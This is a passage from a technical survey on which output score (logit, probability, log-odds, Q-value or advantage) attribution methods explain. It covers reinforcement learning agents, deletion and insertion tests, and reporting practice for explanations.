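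When the model is a policy, the score to explain can be an action's logit, its probability, its Q-value, or the value of the state. The Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The state value is the total it can expect if it follows its policy from its present situation. A deep Q-network outputs one Q-value per action and normally takes the action with the highest. An actor-critic agent outputs a logit for each action (the actor) and a single state value (the critic).

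### Adding 5 to every action

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for a policy, as it does for a classifier, and the usual training doesn't determine the logits' overall level.

Adding 5 to every Q-value also leaves the best action unchanged, but it means the agent is predicted to earn 5 more points whatever it does. Training also determines the level of the Q-values. Q-learning compares each Q-value with the reward the agent received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state, so an arbitrary shift in one state would show up as an error. The explanation of a single Q-value is therefore well defined, unlike that of a single logit, but it may not explain why the agent chose that action.

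Suppose a game agent has Q-values of 12 for "left", 9 for "right" and 10 for "jump", so it goes left. A spare life adds 5 to all three. A coin on the left adds 1 to "left", and an enemy on the right subtracts 4 from "right". The table shows each feature's contribution to several target scores, measured by comparing the full state with one that lacks the feature. The state value is the highest Q-value, and the last column applies a softmax to the Q-values.

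| Feature | Effect on the Q-values (left, right, jump) | State value | Q-value of "left" | "Left" minus "right" | Softmax of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare life | (5, 5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Enemy | (0, −4, 0) | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0.58 |

The agent goes left because of the enemy, since "right" would have a Q-value of 13 without it. Yet the enemy's attribution is zero in the explanation of the Q-value of "left", where the spare life has the largest attribution. In the explanation of the state value, the enemy's attribution is negative.

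Subtracting one action's Q-value from another's cancels the part they share and leaves a difference in units of reward. Some methods covered in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) split this difference into separate parts of the reward, which shows what the agent trades off.

### Predicting reward and choosing an action

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give an exact example using a grid with four non-terminal squares, where north is always the best move. The Q-value of going north is 8 in the first row and 9 in the second. An observer who knows neither coordinate predicts 8.5, and learning that the agent is in the first row lowers the prediction to 8. The row coordinate therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.5, although the agent would go north without knowing its row.

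The opposite failure occurs in the paper's tic-tac-toe example. Against a perfect opponent, the agent always draws, so the value of every state it can reach is zero. Attributions for the state value are then zero for all nine squares, even when the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block.

Explaining an action's probability would show what influenced the choice, but not whether the choice mattered. Beechey and colleagues describe a driver who turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise, at a junction where both routes are equally long. The sign strongly affects the probability of turning left but not the length of the trip. To explain performance, they hide a feature from the agent in one state, let it act on the remaining features, and measure the change in expected reward.

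The split also appears in trained networks. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines a state value and an advantage into each Q-value. The advantage measures how much the action's value exceeds the state's. In the driving game Enduro, gradient maps for the state value highlighted the road and especially the horizon, where new cars appear. *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (2021) adds that the advantage part responds when a crash is imminent. The Q-values alone don't determine the two parts, since adding 5 to the state value and subtracting 5 from every advantage leaves the Q-values unchanged. The architecture therefore needs another constraint, such as setting the selected action's advantage to zero.

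In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) computed attributions for the state value. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is for reaching a coin, so the state value estimates the time-discounted probability of success. They applied Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, with a baseline of zero activations. They describe positive attributions as "good news" and negative ones as "bad news", and note that the method would work for any of the network's outputs.

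The maps helped reveal errors. In one frame, the network mistook a shape in the background for a coin, and the state value rose from 95% to 98%. In another, it mistook the player's character for a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so the maps explain wrong predictions here rather than actions.

Hilton and colleagues also edited the weights to remove a feature that the maps had linked to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. This confirms that the policy used the feature. But the actor and the critic share that hidden layer, so the edit affected both, and the test doesn't show that a map for an action would have looked like the map for the state value.

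### SARFA and the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method designed to remove the part of the Q-values that is common to all actions. In one example, the chess engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen lowers the value of nearly every move, so methods that track the Q-value or the state value highlight that queen, although it plays no part in the trap.

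Their method, SARFA, removes one feature at a time and computes two quantities. The first is Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share of a softmax over the Q-values, as in the last column of the table. The second compares the other actions with each other. SARFA applies a softmax to their Q-values alone, before and after the removal, and measures the KL divergence D between the two distributions. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

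$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

K is 1 if removing the feature leaves the other actions' relative standing unchanged, and approaches 0 as that standing changes more. Puri and colleagues want features that mainly affect other actions to score low.

In the game example, SARFA gives the spare life 0, the coin 0.30 and the enemy 0.53, a sensible order. But the second quantity lowers the score of evidence against a rival action, even when that evidence decides the choice. Suppose the enemy is deadlier and rules out going right more clearly, lowering "right" from 13 to 0 instead of to 9. Its Δp rises slightly to 0.62, but D grows so much that its SARFA score falls to 0.17, below the coin's, which is now 0.26.

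The softmax also makes the result depend on the units of reward. If the game awarded ten times as many points for everything, the best action would stay the same, but the Q-values would be 120, 90 and 100. The softmax would then saturate, and the coin's score would fall from 0.30 to about 0.0001. A policy's logits don't have this problem, because the agent's action probabilities determine the differences between them.

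Puri and colleagues tested the maps by asking forty chess players to solve fifteen puzzles. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, and 25% with maps of the change in the chosen move's Q-value, a score Iyer and colleagues used earlier. The paper describes the Q-value maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts its own figures. The study shows that SARFA's maps make better hints, but a good hint points to the pieces involved in the solution, whether or not those pieces determined the engine's choice.

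Three experts also marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA matched their markings better than the earlier methods did. All the methods can remove one piece at a time, so this comparison comes close to testing the score alone. However, it compares SARFA's composite score with Q-values and other earlier scores, not a policy's logit with its probability, and it measures agreement with the experts.

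### Testing value and advantage separately

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, trained deep Q-networks on four Atari games and compared five saliency-map methods on 1,000 states per game. To test each map, they started with a fully covered frame, uncovered pixels in the order given by the map, and recorded the network's output for the action the agent had originally chosen. If the map is good, that output should rise quickly.

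They ran the test with the Q-value to measure how well a map captures the state's value, and again with the advantage to measure how well it captures the choice. Here are the results for two of the methods when black pixels covered the frame. Higher is better, but the two scores have different scales.

| Game | Q-value, occlusion | Q-value, SARFA | Advantage, occlusion | Advantage, SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
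| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

In every game, occlusion, which explains the chosen action's Q-value, did better on the Q-value, and SARFA did better on the advantage. In the examples they looked at, Huber and colleagues never saw SARFA highlight the score displayed on the screen, although the other methods regularly did. Like the spare life, the displayed score helps to predict future reward but doesn't favour any action.

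The pattern depends on the colour of the covering. When random pixels covered the frame instead, both methods did poorly, and in two games random maps beat every method on the advantage. Changing the colour or noise each method used to make its maps restored much of the performance on random pixels, but the methods then lost their performance on black ones. The standard deviations were also often as large as the averages.

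Another experiment by Huber and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the score. Noise Sensitivity blurs part of the frame and adds up the squared changes in all the actions' outputs. Its maps hardly changed when they randomized the output layer's weights, which suggests that the maps didn't depend much on what that layer had learned. When they kept the blur but used only the chosen action's Q-value, the maps depended much more on those weights. But this Q-value still includes whatever is common to all the actions, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of the state from the reasons for the choice.

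### Policies that are almost certain

Reinforcement learning pushes a softmax policy toward certainty. Suppose the Q-values are fixed and training adjusts the logits to increase the expected reward, $\sum_a p_a Q_a$. The softmax derivative gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}\sum_j p_j Q_j = p_a\Big(Q_a - \sum_j p_j Q_j\Big)$$

For the best action, the right-hand side stays positive as long as any worse action has some probability. The best action's logit therefore keeps rising relative to the others, more and more slowly, and only an infinite margin would be optimal. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) similarly describe the usual improvement step as acting greedily on the current Q-values.

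Many training methods add a bonus for randomness, which stops the differences between logits from growing without limit. If the bonus is β times the policy's entropy, the optimal logits for two actions differ by the difference in their Q-values divided by β. With β = 0.01 and Q-values that differ by 0.1, the logits differ by 10. So a policy can still be saturated, especially in states where the choice of action matters most.

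Using probability as the output score distorts comparisons between the frames of an episode. Suppose covering the ball lowers the log-odds of the chosen action by 3 in two frames. If the log-odds started at 0 in the first frame, meaning the agent was undecided, the probability falls by 0.45. If it started at 10 in the second, the probability falls by only 0.0009. In a video with one brightness scale, the ball would be highlighted in the first frame but not visibly in the second, although its effect on the log-odds was the same. Rescaling each frame separately would make the second highlight visible, but would also remove any real difference in strength between frames.

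A video of probability maps can be brightest in the frames where the choice of action matters least. On an empty road in Enduro, steering left or right makes little difference, so a policy trained with an entropy bonus would stay close to undecided, and its maps would be bright. When a crash is imminent, one action is much better, so the policy saturates and the maps dim.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used logits for their saliency videos. They blurred a small region of the current frame and measured its saliency as half the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. Their only stated reason for using logits is that they "gave sharper saliency maps" than probabilities. They give no measurement of this difference, but saturation would explain it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) also treats logits as the standard output for such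 maps.

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" scores an image region by half the sum of the squared changes in the policy's logits when the region is blurred. This avoids the saturation that affects probabilities, but it also counts any shift common to all the logits, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged. In a policy with three actions, a region that shifts every logit by 5 scores 37.5 despite having no effect on behaviour, while a region that changes only one rival action's logit by 4 scores 8. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change before squaring would give scores of 0 and 5.3 instead.

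Greydanus and colleagues made separate maps for the critic, using the squared change in the state value. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien when the agent began to aim at it, and the critic's map highlighted the alien later, just before the reward. In Breakout, the critic's map was fairly inactive until the agent began to tunnel through the wall, then highlighted the tunnel's location for about 70 frames. In Pong, the maps showed little besides the agent's paddle as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had memorized a sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. They based these findings on videos of three episodes per game. The common shift could have affected the actor's maps, but not the critic's.

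A limited literature search found no study that explains the same policies with the same method and changes only whether the target score is a logit or a probability. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most saliency studies of agents inspect a few state-action pairs from a single agent by eye. Inspection on that scale would not be enough to establish how the choice of score changes attributions.

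*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) patched activations inside the policy network of Leela, a strong chess engine, to test whether the network considers future moves, and measured the effect on the log-odds of the correct move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on puzzles where the network gives the correct move only a small probability. It argues that the log-odds still works there, because disrupting look-ahead should reduce whatever probability look-ahead produced. As in the tests on GPT-2's negative name movers, the log-odds can fall a long way even when the probability is too close to zero to fall much.

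Log-odds fail for an exactly deterministic policy because they are infinite. Beechey and colleagues' 2025 framework avoids this by explaining probabilities. When a feature is unknown, they average the policy's action probabilities over the states the agent might be in, given the features it knows. In one example, a car turns right with probability 1 at a junction. An agent that knew neither the sign's direction nor its distance would turn right with probability 0.5. Knowing either feature alone would raise this to 1, so the two features split the increase equally and each gets 0.25. Of all policies that use only the known features, the averaged policy comes closest to the original's probabilities. Averaging logits would not generally give that policy.

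A policy can be nearly certain what to do but split the probability among actions that have the same effect. CoinRun has nine actions, three of which do nothing. If each of the three has a probability of 0.33, the agent is almost sure to do nothing, though no single action looks certain. The log-odds of one such action mostly compare it with the other two, so a gradient gives almost no credit to a feature that favours doing nothing. A user can avoid this by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions and explaining the log-odds of the total.

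### Actions on a continuous scale

The actions of a robot's motor or a factory's compressor are continuous, so the policy often outputs the mean μ of a normal distribution with fixed variance σ² and samples the action from it. Without a softmax, there are no competing logits and no arbitrary constant that could be added to all of them. Because any exact action has probability zero, Beechey and colleagues' 2025 framework explains the mean action, such as the torque a controller applies to balance a pendulum.

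The probability density of the action taken may seem like the natural replacement for the probability, but it makes a poor target score. The gradient of its logarithm is

$$\nabla \log p(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla \mu$$

which is zero for every feature when the agent takes its mean action, and changes sign depending on which side of the mean the random draw falls. The gradient of μ has neither defect. It can still vanish if the network squashes its output into a fixed range, such as 0 to 100% power. The user can then explain the value before the squashing, and with one output this only rescales a gradient map, as with a sigmoid.

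When a policy has several outputs, the user has to choose one to explain or combine them. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) studies an agent that sets the compressors in an industrial compressed-air system, and applies SHAP to the sum of all the action outputs. The attributions show what raises or lowers the total. But if high pressure makes the agent turn one compressor up by 30 points and another down by 30, the changes cancel in the sum and pressure gets no attribution for them. Explaining each compressor's setting separately would show both effects.

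## How should explanation methods be compared, and what should a report state?

Researchers mostly compare attribution methods by removing the features that each method ranks highest and measuring how the model's output changes. The tester has to choose which output score to measure, just as the user chose one to explain. If the two scores differ, the result depends on both.

### Deletion and insertion tests

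*RISE* (2018), the paper that introduced the random-mask method of that name, also proposed the deletion and insertion tests. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the image's pixels by their attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the first few pixels on the list with an uninformative value, such as black.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the score of the target class.
4. Repeat until no original pixels remain, then compute the area under the curve of recorded scores.

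In the deletion test, a small area means the score fell quickly, so the map ranked important pixels early. The insertion test starts from a baseline, such as a blurred copy of the image, and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. The tester follows the same class throughout, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies. Otherwise, if the model's prediction switched from "dog" to "cat" halfway through, the recorded score could rise again.

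The score varies between papers. *RISE* measures the class's probability, as does the insertion test in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025). *EvalAttAI* (2023) measures accuracy. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) replaced 9 × 9 pixel regions with random values and measured the drop in the "prediction score". *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) removed single pixels and measured the "target activation". Srinivas and Fleuret cite the last two papers as measuring logits. *Navigating Disagreement* allows either a probability or a logit, so two teams could follow its definition but run different tests.

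The choice of score can decide the result of a comparison. Suppose that removing the fur, leash or muzzle in the running example exactly undoes that feature's effect on the three logits. The map for dog's logit ranks the features fur, leash, muzzle, and the map for dog's probability ranks them in reverse.

| Features removed | Dog's logit, logit map's order | Dog's logit, probability map's order | Dog's probability, logit map's order | Dog's probability, probability map's order |
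|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average (lower is better) | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Each map does better on the test that measures the score it was computed for. With only one of these tests, the map computed for that test's score would look clearly better.

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the features. Plain gradient maps for the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds share one order, so they get identical results, and comparing them with these tests wastes computation. The comparison can be useful for methods that combine gradients from several inputs, such as Integrated Gradients, because the order can then depend on which score is explained.

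### Should the test measure logits or probabilities?

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests measure probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. They interpret logits as log-densities, so the change in the dog logit after a deletion is the log of a ratio that compares how typical the altered and original images are of dogs under the model's implicit density. A deletion test on logits therefore measures how sensitive that density is to the deleted pixels, but the classifier's decisions may be sensitive to different pixels.

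The objection depends only on shift invariance, not on the density account. Removing the fur lowers the dog logit by 3 and changes no probability, yet the logit test gives a higher score to the map that ranks the fur first. In the earlier altered model, which adds five times the sky to every logit, a map that ranked the sky first would score even higher.

But a saturated probability barely changes until many features have been removed. Suppose the log-odds of "dog" is 12, and six patches of the image contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 to it. The table shows a deletion test that removes the patches in the correct order, and two tests with one mistake each.

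| Patches removed | Log-odds, correct order | Probability, correct order | Probability, first two patches swapped | Probability, third and fourth swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 | 0.9991 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 6 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

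The two strongest patches account for 9 of the 16 points of log-odds, but the probability is still 0.95 after both are removed. The two mistakes are equally bad in log-odds, since each ranks a patch above one that contributes one point more. In probability, the mistake at the top of the ranking changes the curve by 0.0006 at one step, while the mistake in the middle changes it by 0.23 at one step, about 400 times as much. So for a confident prediction, a probability test is least sensitive to errors among the features that people look at first.

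The choice of output score matters when two curves cross. On an image of a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found that removing pixels in the order ranked by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but removing them in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients changed it more after about 20 pixels. The area under each curve then depends on where the score changes most. If the score were a saturated probability, removing the first 20 pixels would hardly change it, and Integrated Gradients would look better than it does on the log-odds.

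Accuracy is even coarser. For a single image it is 1 until another class overtakes the target and 0 afterwards, so a smooth curve requires many images. In the example, accuracy would stay at 1 until the log-odds reaches zero. However, it measures the decision directly and requires no choice of scale.

The log-odds avoids both problems. Removing the fur leaves it unchanged, and the two ranking mistakes above count equally. It works less well at the end of the curve. Log-odds of −4 and −12 both mean that the model has practically ruled the class out, but they differ by as much as 8 and 0 do, so a few extreme values on nearly empty images can dominate the area. A tester can limit this problem by stopping the curve early, and can show the probability curve next to it.

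Changing the output score does not correct for the way deletion alters the image. *EvalAttAI* points out that models are not trained to interpret missing and replaced pixels, so some of the drop in the score may occur because the altered image is unusual. Sarpong and Commey describe a computationally intensive remedy called ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* adds that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the model's confidence. The model may get there through different internal steps from those it used on the original image.

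### Tests that use the size of the attributions

Other tests ask whether the attributions predict the size of a change. Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey list among the standard measures, is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input, and f is the score the tester measures. The formula assumes that φ explains f. If φ explains a logit and predicts a drop of 5, while f is a probability and can't drop by more than 1, the squared error is at least 16 however good the attributions are. Comparing the infidelity of a logit method with that of a probability method would therefore mostly measure the difference in units.

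Ancona and colleagues proposed Sensitivity-n, a test that is less sensitive to units. It removes random sets of n features and computes the correlation between the sum of their attributions and the change in the output. They sampled 100 sets per input and varied n from one to about 80% of the features. A correlation ignores overall scale, but the shape of the softmax still affects the result. They proved that the methods they studied, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, can exactly predict the effect of removing every set of features only if the model behaves linearly.

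A model can be linear on the log-odds and strongly curved on the probability. In the earlier example, features i, j and k add 3, −2.9 and 5 to the log-odds, whichever other features are present. Integrated Gradients on the log-odds therefore predicts the effect of every removal exactly, and the correlation is 1 for every n where it is defined. On the probability, it assigns 0.028, −0.027 and 0.046, while removing each feature alone lowers the probability by 0.006, −0.0003 and 0.043, which gives a correlation of 0.78. The model and the method are the same in both cases, so the lower correlation is due to the curvature of the sigmoid and is not evidence that the method became less faithful.

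### Separating the method from the score

Suppose a paper compares method 1, which explains logits, with method 2, which explains probabilities, using an insertion test that measures probabilities. If method 2 does better, the reason could be either the method itself or the score it explains, and readers can't determine which from the paper's data.

In a crossed design, the tester runs each method on each target score, then evaluates every resulting map with each score. This table shows invented average insertion scores, where higher is better. Every curve is rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and the full image is 1.

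| Method (invented data) | Score it explains | Test on the logit | Test on the probability | Test on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logit | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Probability | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Logit | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Probability | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The original paper would have contained only two of these numbers, 0.50 for method 1 on the logit and 0.62 for method 2 on the probability. The full table shows that method 1 is better by 0.04 whenever both methods explain the same score, on all three tests. The gap that the paper reported splits into two parts:

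$$\underbrace{0.62 - 0.50}_{\text{reported gap}} = \underbrace{(0.62 - 0.66)}_{\text{method, same score}} + \underbrace{(0.66 - 0.50)}_{\text{score, same method}}$$

Method 2 itself worsened the test result by 0.04, but its target score improved it by 0.16. The effect of the target score also depends on the test. Explaining the probability instead of the logit improves the result by 0.16 when the test measures probability and by 0.08 when it measures log-odds, but worsens it by 0.08 when the test measures the logit.

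In real data, which method is better may depend on the output score. For example, if method 2's result on the probability were 0.70 instead of 0.62, it would beat method 1 with probabilities but lose to it with logits. The backdoor benchmark's results showed this kind of pattern.

Adding a second target score to the design doubles the number of attribution runs, but adding test scores requires no extra runs of the model. Each run on an altered image returns all the logits, and the tester can compute every test score from them.

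Published studies have used parts of the design. Kim and colleagues ran one method on two target scores, while Huber and colleagues kept the maps fixed and evaluated them with both the Q-value and the advantage.

Delaunay comes closest to the whole design for a single method. He compared two versions of KernelSHAP that differ only in their target score, which is log-odds with the logit link and probability without it. He tested both versions on both scores by removing the top-ranked words. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the average drop in log-odds was 4.93 with the link, 4.71 without it, 4.80 for LIME and 4.14 for leaving out one word at a time. The version with the link also had the largest drop in probability, at 0.664, so its lead can't come only from being tested on the score it explains. However, its margin over plain KernelSHAP was under 5%, and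 across all four models the link's advantage was detectable only on the log-odds.

A test that does not measure an output score, such as checking whether a map contains a backdoor trigger or a planted code word, can help decide between tied methods. ROAR also treats all methods equally, because it measures each by the accuracy of a retrained model. Such tests can still favour some explanations. For example, a trigger test may favour logit maps.

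### One target function for every method

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) explicitly required a matched target score. They studied a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of features, few of which are active at once. They trained two small classifiers, or probes, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive, and explained the probes' predictions with several attribution methods.

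All the methods applied to one probe had to explain the same function, which was the log-odds for the logistic regression and the score before the sigmoid for a small neural network. The paper argues that a comparison would otherwise mix differences in what the methods explain with differences in the quality of their explanations.

The rule also let them check their code. When a probe is linear and the target is its log-odds, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (measured from the same baseline) must give identical values. Their values differed by less than one millionth. If they had applied one method to the probability by mistake, the check would have failed.

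On the neural network, where the three methods could differ, their rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80. The target score was fixed, so this range reflects differences between the methods. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* changed only the score, and its correlations fell within the same range. The studies used different models and features, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the disagreements from changing the method and from changing the score both look too large to ignore.

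Xie and Al-Moubayed warn against comparing attribution sizes between the two probes, because they regard log-odds and pre-sigmoid scores as different scales. For a model with one sigmoid output, log-odds and the pre-sigmoid score are the same quantity. The warning is still sensible, because two probes can differ in confidence.

They used the same target score for every method but a different score for the test. They changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's own logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful", because they wanted to know whether the features matter to GPT-2, and the probe is only a proxy for it. A poor result therefore has two possible causes. The attribution may misdescribe the probe, or the probe may use the features differently from GPT-2. Also measuring the effect of the same changes on the probe's log-odds would have distinguished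 these causes.

For the linear probe, the size of the SHAP values predicted the size of the effect on GPT-2 with a correlation of 0.26, but their sign hardly predicted its direction (−0.05). The probe's weights predicted the direction much better (0.41). The baseline explains much of the SHAP values' failure to predict direction, which the paper treats as a failure of attribution. A feature's overall SHAP value here is its weight times the difference between its average activation in 2,000 test reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is largely chance. The test always raised the feature, so the direction of the effect on the probe depended only on the sign of the weight.

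Xie and Al-Moubayed used a third score, another probe's probability, to decide how strongly to change the features. They looked for the smallest change that moved this probability by at least 0.02 on average and saturated at most 25% of the examples (a probability below 0.02 or above 0.98). The strongest setting they tried moved the probability by 0.30 but saturated 26% of the examples, so it exceeded the limit. They acknowledge the mismatch between this probability and the logit difference in the final test, which makes it easy for readers to judge how much the mismatch matters.

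### What the 2026 checklist covers

Sarpong and Commey end their survey by proposing a ten-item checklist, which they do not present as an agreed standard. Three items specify the question by naming the model and its output, the features and how the map displays them, and the baseline. Four more cover the method, including how it treats absent features and the size of its approximation error. The last three cover the evidence, such as whether randomizing the model's weights changes the map.

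The first item on the checklist is the output score, a scalar such as the class logit, post-softmax probability, regression output or loss. No item mentions temperature, a named alternative class or the number format. The item on tests covers reporting at least one measure of faithfulness, but not which output score that measure uses.

The survey's sample report describes Integrated Gradients on the pre-softmax logit of a ResNet-50, with a blurred baseline and 200 steps. It gives an insertion score of 0.74 but doesn't specify whether the insertion curve measures the logit or the probability. It also states that the method satisfies implementation invariance, but for a logit this depends on whether the model's output is defined as the logits or the probabilities.

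Another sample explains a credit-risk model made of boosted decision trees and gives the target as "probability of default". Such models usually sum their trees' outputs as log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end, so the phrase could mean that the attributions divide the probability among the input features, or only that the model predicts a probability. Writing the target as a formula would remove the ambiguity.

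The survey's advice on disagreement is also slightly inconsistent. Its general principle is that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if both methods treat absent features the same way and use the same baseline, path and perturbations. That list omits the target score, but in the practical procedure a few pages later, users first confirm that both methods explain the same output. The procedure's order is better, because changing only the score can lower the correlation between explanations almost as far as in a study the survey cites by Krishna and colleagues, where explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5.

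### What do methods and tools explain by default?

Many papers don't name their target score and rely on the usual one for their method. This table lists the usual target score for each method, according to the works that introduce or describe it.

| Method | Usual target score | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Logit | Simonyan and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | Logit, with any differentiable output permitted | Selvaraju and colleagues |
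| Integrated Gradients | A function with values between 0 and 1 | Sundararajan and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT | Preferably the logit, minus the mean contribution over all classes | Shrikumar and colleagues |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The value of the target output neuron | Ancona and colleagues |
| Occlusion, in its original form | Probability of the correct class | Ancona and colleagues |
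| RISE | Probability | Scafarto and colleagues |
| LIME | Whatever function the user supplies | Sarpong and Commey |
| KernelSHAP | The model's output, or its log-odds with a logit link | Delaunay |
| SHAP for deep networks | Preferably the score before the sigmoid | Xie and Al-Moubayed |

A method's name doesn't determine which score it explains, though. For Integrated Gradients, Sarpong and Commey's sample report uses the logit, while Kim and colleagues' code applies a softmax first. The DeepLIFT entry is unusual because the subtraction turns the logit into a centred logit, so a user who runs DeepLIFT on the logit without the subtraction explains a different score.

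The model's final layer often determines which score the software explains. General libraries such as Captum and pytorch-grad-cam attribute whatever number the network returns for the chosen class. If the network ends in a linear layer, that number is a logit. Keras's ready-made image classifiers normally end in a softmax, so the same kind of call would explain a probability. Other libraries have a setting for the score. In SHAP, `link` controls the scale for KernelSHAP, and `model_output` does so for tree models. Inseq, a library for language models, lets the user select the function to attribute. Defaults can change between versions, so a report should state the setting and the version number.

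With any tool, if the scores for one input all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, the network returns probabilities. If the method satisfies completeness, the user can also check which score was explained by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in each candidate score between the baseline and the input.

The check matters for test software too. Sarpong and Commey recommend the Quantus toolkit for such tests, and it has an option to apply a softmax to the model's output. If the network already ends in a softmax, this option applies a second one to the probabilities. With a thousand classes, a probability of 1 then becomes e/(e + 999), or about 0.003, and a probability of 0 becomes about 0.001. A deletion curve on this scale would look almost flat for every method.

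### What to report

The following items would let a reader reproduce an attribution and judge whether a comparison is fair.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target score | A formula, such as $\log(p_c/(1-p_c))$, instead of "the output" |
| Class or action | Whether it is the predicted, correct or chosen one, and the named alternative if the score is a difference |
| Temperature | Its value, and any calibration before the attribution |
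| Baseline | The reference input, and with several references, whether averaging comes before or after the conversion to log-odds |
| Normalization across inputs | Whether each map has its own scale or all maps share one, and whether rescaling comes before averaging |
| Numerical precision | The number format, and whether the score comes from the logits or from rounded probabilities |
| Score in each test | The formula behind every deletion, insertion or infidelity result |
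| Agreement with a second score | The rank correlation between the maps for the two scores |

The last item shows readers how much the choice of score matters for a particular model, and it requires only one more attribution run per input. The second score must be one that could give a different order. If the first attributions are plain gradients of the probability or the log-odds, the second score should be the logit. For a policy, if the first score is the log-odds of the chosen action, the second might be that action's logit.

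The correlation should leave out features that have zero attribution in both maps. Xie and Al-Moubayed follow a similar rule, because thousands of shared zeros would make two rankings look similar even if they matched only on those features. A large black border in an image would have the same effect. A report should also state whether the ranking uses signed or absolute values, since changing the output score can affect the two differently.

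A caption or methods section can fit all of this into one sentence, here with an invented correlation:

> The maps show Integrated Gradients (200 steps, blurred-image baseline) for the log-odds of the predicted class against all others, log(p/(1 − p)), computed from 32-bit logits at temperature 1 without calibration. All maps share one colour scale. The deletion and insertion curves show both the log-odds and the probability of that class. The median Spearman correlation between these maps and those for the predicted class's logit is 0.58, using signed values and excluding pixels that are zero in both maps.
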